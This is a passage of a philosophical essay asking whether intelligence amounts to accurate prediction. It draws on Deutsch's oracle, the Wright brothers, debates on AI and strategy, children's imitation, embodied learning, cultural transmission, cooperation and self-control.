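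Michael Scriven challenged the other half of the thesis with paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a minority of them. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but a doctor who knew about the syphilis would have predicted that the patient would probably not develop it. When predictions are expressed as probabilities, however, knowing about the syphilis greatly improves the forecast even though paresis remains unlikely. Suppose a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, compared with one in 1,000 people overall. When a patient develops it, a doctor who knew about the syphilis gets a base-2 log score of −2, and one who didn't gets about −10.

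In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas suggests that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, without trying to revive the symmetry thesis. The hurricane example fits this view. Deutsch cares what causes tomorrow's wind because hurricanes can do things that areas of high pressure can't, and he wants to be ready for them.

### When no prediction is missing

Deutsch's oracle is a harder test, because it can predict the result of every intervention in every circumstance. Some of its answers would help us fix the exploding spaceship. If exactly one of the ship's 1,000 parts is faulty, we can find it in about ten questions by asking what would happen if we replaced half of the parts with sound ones, then repeating this with whichever half contains the fault. But this works only if the design is otherwise good and we know what a sound part is like, which takes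 some understanding of spaceships.

The oracle could do much more if we asked it about people. Hiring a thousand engineers to spend 30 years designing a spaceship is a possible experiment, and its outcome includes their plans. The oracle could predict those plans without our hiring anyone. It could also predict the textbook that a thousand physicists would write about why the ship works. So Deutsch is wrong that an oracle for *any* possible experiment couldn't give us a design or a new theory. He points out that some experiments would be too complicated to describe to the oracle, and this might be one of them. The explanation would also still come from the physicists' way of thinking, even if they never did the work.

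Whether the oracle itself understands anything depends on how it works, which Deutsch doesn't say. If it looks up each answer in an infinite table, Block's objection applies to it. If it calculates the answers from a few laws, it contains much of what physicists are looking for, although its owners can't see those laws.

If the oracle's owners don't understand rockets, they have to consult it about every design, while a good engineer could predict many of its answers without asking. By that measure, the owners lack predictions of their own. Deutsch is right that owning a perfect predictor wouldn't make them understand rockets. But he hasn't shown that an engineer's understanding consists of more than the ability to make such predictions quickly, from limited knowledge, and to think of the designs worth asking about. The oracle doesn't supply this last ability unless someone thinks to ask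 it what engineers would propose.

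## Does human thinking do something that prediction leaves out?

People think of things like spaceships, which Deutsch's oracle never proposes unless someone thinks to ask. They also hold on to unpopular theories, learn by handling objects, copy their elders and stick to plans. Critics and defenders of the prediction account have suggested that each of these is part of human intelligence but isn't prediction. If they are right about one of them, it might refute the account, add a component to it, or only help explain how people come to predict so well.

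### Believing in flight before the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories about what could happen and then act to bring it about. They think new knowledge often requires a "data-belief asymmetry", a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence, or even against it, and leads someone to create the missing evidence. This differs from the usual view of rationality, which holds that the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it.

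Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that a machine heavy enough to carry a person would never fly. Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Wilbur Wright joked in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers divided the task into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering) and worked on each, rather than asking whether past evidence favoured flight. They studied how birds position their wings to turn, built a wind tunnel to compare wing shapes, and found that Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

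Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. A fair test would have to include everyone who persisted against the evidence, including those who tried to build perpetual-motion machines.

The evidence against flight was also weaker than they suggest. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before he died, and in 1896 an unmanned steam-powered model built by Langley flew more than half a mile. LeConte made the same mistake as the farmer with the barometer. He relied on the weights of birds, which show what evolution has produced with muscle, when he needed to know what would happen if someone attached an engine to a wing. The Wrights predicted better than LeConte because they studied what makes a wing work.

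An experimenter also doesn't need to believe more than the evidence supports. Suppose an inventor gives a flying machine a 5% chance of working. Building it costs 10 and success is worth 100, so building it without testing loses 5 on average. A wind-tunnel test costs 1. The wings have a 20% chance of passing, which would raise the machine's chance of working to 25%. If they fail, the machine can't work. Building the machine after a pass gains 25 − 10 = 15 on average, so testing first is worth 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2. The inventor should therefore run the test, while still believing, in line with the evidence, that the machine will probably never fly. Real inventors may need more conviction than this to persist for years, but the extra conviction helps by keeping them motivated, not by improving their judgement.

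A bold theory is therefore a prediction about actions that nobody has tried. Felin and Holweg accept that theories have a "predictive" function, though they distinguish this function from extrapolating from data. If prediction includes predicting the results of new actions, the Wrights' theory of lift made predictions they could test in a wind tunnel. Their case shows that past frequencies can be a poor guide to new actions, but it doesn't refute the prediction account.

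### Can a machine have a new theory?

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) is a debate about whether AI could do the same kind of thinking for a business. Felin argued that it couldn't. He imagined a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, when Galileo was on trial for saying that the Earth goes round the sun. If someone asked the model about Galileo, it would produce an answer calling the idea delusional, because that was the view in nearly all its training text. Felin pointed out that researchers in Zurich have since built similar models, called Ranke-4B, using books and newspapers from before cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. According to him, these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and can't produce anything useful about the future.

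This is weak evidence about AI in general. The models are small by current standards, and Felin doesn't report how well their forecasts matched later events or how they compared with forecasts by people living at the time. Most educated people in 1633 would have failed his test too. A better experiment would give a much stronger model the astronomical records of the period, let it request new observations, and see whether it came to favour the sun-centred theory.

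Felipe Csaszar replied that people also learn only from experience, so learning from the past doesn't by itself rule out original thought. He suggested that AI could find new strategies by searching huge numbers of combinations, having several models criticize one another's proposals, or combining language models with other kinds of predictor. Karim Lakhani added that the Wrights had built on 30 years of other people's research and failures. In his view, most innovation recombines existing knowledge, which AI can do faster than people.

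Felin's best answer is that there are far too many combinations to try, and nearly all are useless, so recombination doesn't explain how anyone picks the promising ones. Part of the solution, as in chess, is a value function, which in this case predicts which ideas are worth pursuing. Felin doubts that past data can supply such a function, and cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning. They became better at picking companies that resembled earlier successes, but less likely to back the unusual ones that produced rare, enormous gains.

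Part of that failure may come from predicting the wrong thing. Suppose one start-up has a 50% chance of doubling an investor's money, and another has a 2% chance of multiplying it by 200. Otherwise the investor loses everything. A tool that ranks start-ups by their chance of success ranks the first higher, but the first returns an average of £1 per pound invested and the second returns £4. Felin also cites a finding that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. Anyone who knows about this pattern can use it in a forecast, though Felin takes it as a reason to distrust averages. It is still difficult to estimate a 2% chance when there are hardly any similar cases to learn from.

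### Imitation and exploration

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues make a related argument from how children learn. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as a technology for passing on what people already know, like writing or libraries. Children imitate too, but they also explore to find out what is true. In one experiment, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is the object people most associate with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven usually chose the teapot, and adults did so even more often. Most of the language models did much worse, although GPT-4 came fairly close to the children.

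Those models are now several generations old, so their scores matter less than the distinction between imitation and exploration. Imitation means predicting what people would say, and a model can do that very well while learning people's mistakes. Truth-seeking exploration tests predictions against the world. A child who drops a spoon from a high chair ten times is collecting data about what follows from an action, which an accurate predictor needs. Exploration therefore explains how people come to predict well. But the child also has to choose what to try, which is harder to explain.

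A puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker shows why. People get a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Far more people find this solution when the tacks are beside the box than inside it. If asked, almost anyone would correctly predict that the box could hold up the candle, but many never think of using it because they see it only as a container. These people have a clear goal and can predict the result of the right action, yet they fail. This is a human version of the case against the simplest sufficiency claim.

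### Who chooses the question?

In research, noticing a good question is the equivalent of noticing the box. Mari Sako, another contributor to the strategy debate, points out that professionals have to work out what the problem is, whereas people taking exams are given it. Recent results in AI research and mathematics suggest that machines have advanced much further at answering questions than at choosing them.

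Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the judges had already worked on these questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, which stronger models have since replaced. Still, the study shows that an agent can carry out experiments without producing research that specialists accept.

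Mathematics looks more favourable to AI. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If the checked results are also new, they contradict Felin and Holweg's statement that a language model can't solve new problems. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. One of the claimed results is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which mathematicians posed decades ago. Epoch AI's set of open Erdős problems also consists of questions that Paul Erdős had already posed. Solving one of these problems is a discovery, but it doesn't show that the model could have come up with the question.

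These successes also don't show that training on prediction is enough, because the systems rely on reinforcement learning as well, and some search through many attempts or use other programs to check their work. The successes are evidence of what a predictor can do when it is combined with a goal, search and feedback.

A machine can partly make up for a lack of inspiration by making many attempts. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing an excellent question each time, 5,000 independent attempts will produce about five on average, and almost certainly at least one. But someone has to recognize them. A judge who accepts every excellent question and only 1% of the others will still approve about 50 of those others, so fewer than one in ten approved questions will be excellent. Recognizing a good question means predicting what people would learn by pursuing it, and this prediction has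 to be very accurate when excellent questions are so rare.

The proposals may also be too alike. In Chatterji and colleagues' debate, Jessica Hullman cites several studies in which language models' ideas were less novel than people's. James Evans reports that scientists who adopt AI tools receive 160% more citations, but that the range of questions they study shrinks towards established areas with plenty of data. This shows that a tool can improve scientists' answers without improving their choice of questions. The narrowing may reflect scientists' incentives as much as the abilities of AI, since a tool that works best on large datasets makes topics with plenty of data more rewarding.

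The simple account therefore has to include the ability to come up with questions and ideas. Prediction can help with this, because a system can predict what an inventive person would propose and which proposals will succeed. But a system that judges proposals accurately still needs a source of proposals. AIXI's formula includes every possible action, whereas any real mind has to generate a short list, and the quality of that list greatly affects how intelligently it acts.

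### Learning with a body

Defenders of the prediction account have changed it too. In *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens say that the accuracy of an organism's predictions depends on how useful they are for action. They say the purpose of predicting is control, which means keeping the body in a good state without wasting energy. They also introduce "re-concretisation", or fitting something abstract back to a particular situation. For example, crows that move from a forest to a riverbed still have the abstract goal of hiding food from other crows, but they have to use the riverbank instead of trees and leaves.

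Poth and colleagues think that language models are bad at this because they learn from fixed data and have no bodies. A trained ballet dancer who takes up salsa already has a sense of balance and timing and can feel a partner's lead. A language model can describe the steps, but it has never had to correct its own balance. They also suggest that brains keep details better because each memory activates only a few neurons, so memories overlap little.

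An experiment with kittens supports their emphasis on action. Held and Hein (1963), in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, put pairs of kittens in a round enclosure. One walked, and its movements pulled the other along in a small basket, so that both saw much the same things. The kittens lived in the dark the rest of the time. The active kittens later put out their paws as they approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop, but the passive ones did not. To develop these responses, the kittens had to learn how their own movements changed what they saw. An agent needs to make this kind of prediction.

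The evidence about machines is less convincing. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* cites an image classifier that relied on blurred backgrounds to detect animals, but that is a fault in a much older kind of system. It also cites Chollet's original set of abstract puzzles, on which people had a clear advantage, but the ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 98% for a model without a body. Many AI systems can also now run a program, read the error message and try again, which gives them some of the feedback that a body provides. A robot may still need practice in the physical world to learn to dance, but these results suggest that having a body is only one way to learn what follows from an action.

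The new definition of accuracy also creates a problem for the prediction account. It would make Forecaster Y more accurate than Forecaster X because Y's rain forecasts led to better decisions, even though they were further from the true chances. If the person relying on the forecasts bought a better coat, X could become the more accurate one, although neither the weather nor the forecasts had changed. On this definition, saying that accurate prediction leads to successful action comes close to saying that useful prediction is useful. It is clearer to keep accuracy and usefulness separate, and then ask which accurate predictions an organism needs.

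With that correction, the body fits the three-part view well. It gives an organism many of its goals, such as staying warm and fed. It also limits which actions the organism can take and lets it test what they do.

### Learning from other people

No one could learn everything they need from their own experiments. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to knowledge that builds up over generations. His best example is bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who eat badly prepared manioc can be slowly poisoned over years. Following the tradition is safer than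 experimenting, because someone who left out the later steps would save a lot of work and notice only that the food tasted fine.

People avoid being poisoned here without anyone foreseeing what would happen if they did things differently, which looks like a counterexample to the necessity claim. A cook may predict only that those who follow the custom stay healthy, or may follow it without thinking about health at all. But the custom, like a thermostat, works for one goal in one setting. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, they didn't bring the methods of preparing it, and chronic poisoning followed in some places. A stock of customs can solve many old problems without foresight, but applying those customs to new problems requires someone to know what the steps achieve.

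Humans seem unusually ready to copy. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, using some actions that had no effect. When the box was transparent, so the useless actions were easy to spot, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, while the children kept copying them. The chimpanzees made better use of what they could see, but in a world with many processes like manioc preparation, the children's habit is often wiser, because the adults may know something the children can't observe.

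The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes the difference between humans and other apes to this kind of learning and to cooperation. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a pointing finger, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time. The demonstrators were human, which may have favoured the children. Even so, the results suggest that children start with an advantage in learning from others and only later pull ahead in other areas.

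Culture mostly explains how people come to predict well, but it also poses a problem for the identity claim. A schoolchild who has learned about germs can predict the spread of a disease better than Aristotle could, yet few people would call the child more intelligent, even about disease. Comparing only people who have had the same evidence would avoid this problem, but intelligence would then be the ability to become accurate rather than accuracy itself, as in Chollet's argument about learning.

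Cooperation may require more than accurate prediction and shared goals. Suppose two friends lose each other in a town and have no phones. Meeting at a café would be worth 10 to each, meeting at a car park would be worth 1, and waiting alone would be worth nothing. If each is sure that the other will go to the car park, each should go there too. Their predictions are then correct, they want the same outcome and they follow the standard rule of maximizing expected value, but each gets 1 instead of 10. Under that rule, a friend should choose the café only if they think the chance that the other will go there is above 1 in 11.

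People usually solve this by asking "where should *we* go?", which makes the café the obvious choice. Some game theorists call this team reasoning. In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), Tomasello similarly argues that human thought developed as people learned to pursue joint goals and to see a task from each other's point of view. Each friend made the best choice given what the other was going to do, as a defender of the sufficiency claim can point out, but the pair still did badly, and more accurate predictions wouldn't have helped. They needed a way of choosing together, so cooperation adds something to the rule for choosing.

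### Knowing what to do and doing it

Tjøstheim and Stephens list cognitive control, motivation, creativity and skill as things that accurate prediction doesn't fully cover. The problem of the candle and the box mostly concerns creativity. They say creativity requires some random brain activity to bring up unexpected ideas, and enough control to keep the useless ones from taking over.

Much of skill is prediction that people can't put into words, together with a fast way of turning it into movement. A physicist may be able to calculate the path of a ball exactly and still be unable to juggle, because a juggler also has to predict what will happen when particular signals go to particular muscles. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2000) explains that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and reduces the response to them, which is why tickling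 oneself doesn't work. Practice improves such predictions and makes the right movements quick and automatic.

Motivation partly means having goals, which the account already includes, but a person must also want to make the effort to think. Tjøstheim and Stephens note that people's beliefs about whether they belong, or whether intelligence can improve, affect how hard they try at intellectual work. One of two equally able people may therefore predict less well because they give up after a minute. Motivation of this kind helps explain how people come to predict well, but it also means that a single forecast can be a poor measure of what someone is capable of.

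Self-control is the clearest case in which accurate prediction isn't enough. Someone can correctly predict that another drink will make tomorrow miserable, prefer to avoid that, and still pour the drink. One explanation is that people's preferences change as a temptation gets closer. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days they have to wait. Offered £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31, they compare 100/7 = 14.3 with 110/7.2 = 15.3 and choose to wait for the £110. When the £100 is due, they compare 100 with 110/1.2 = 91.7 and take the £100. Their goal changed even though they were right about the amounts and dates throughout.

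Another explanation is that the goal stays the same but an impulse overrides it, so the person has a sensible rule for choosing but doesn't follow it. The sufficiency claim then holds only if "a rule for choosing" means a rule that actually controls behaviour. Engineers can build that control into a simple program, but people have to work at it. Prediction can help with this too. Someone who foresees that they will give in can ask a friend to hold the money, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. But they have to arrange this while they still want to keep their plan.
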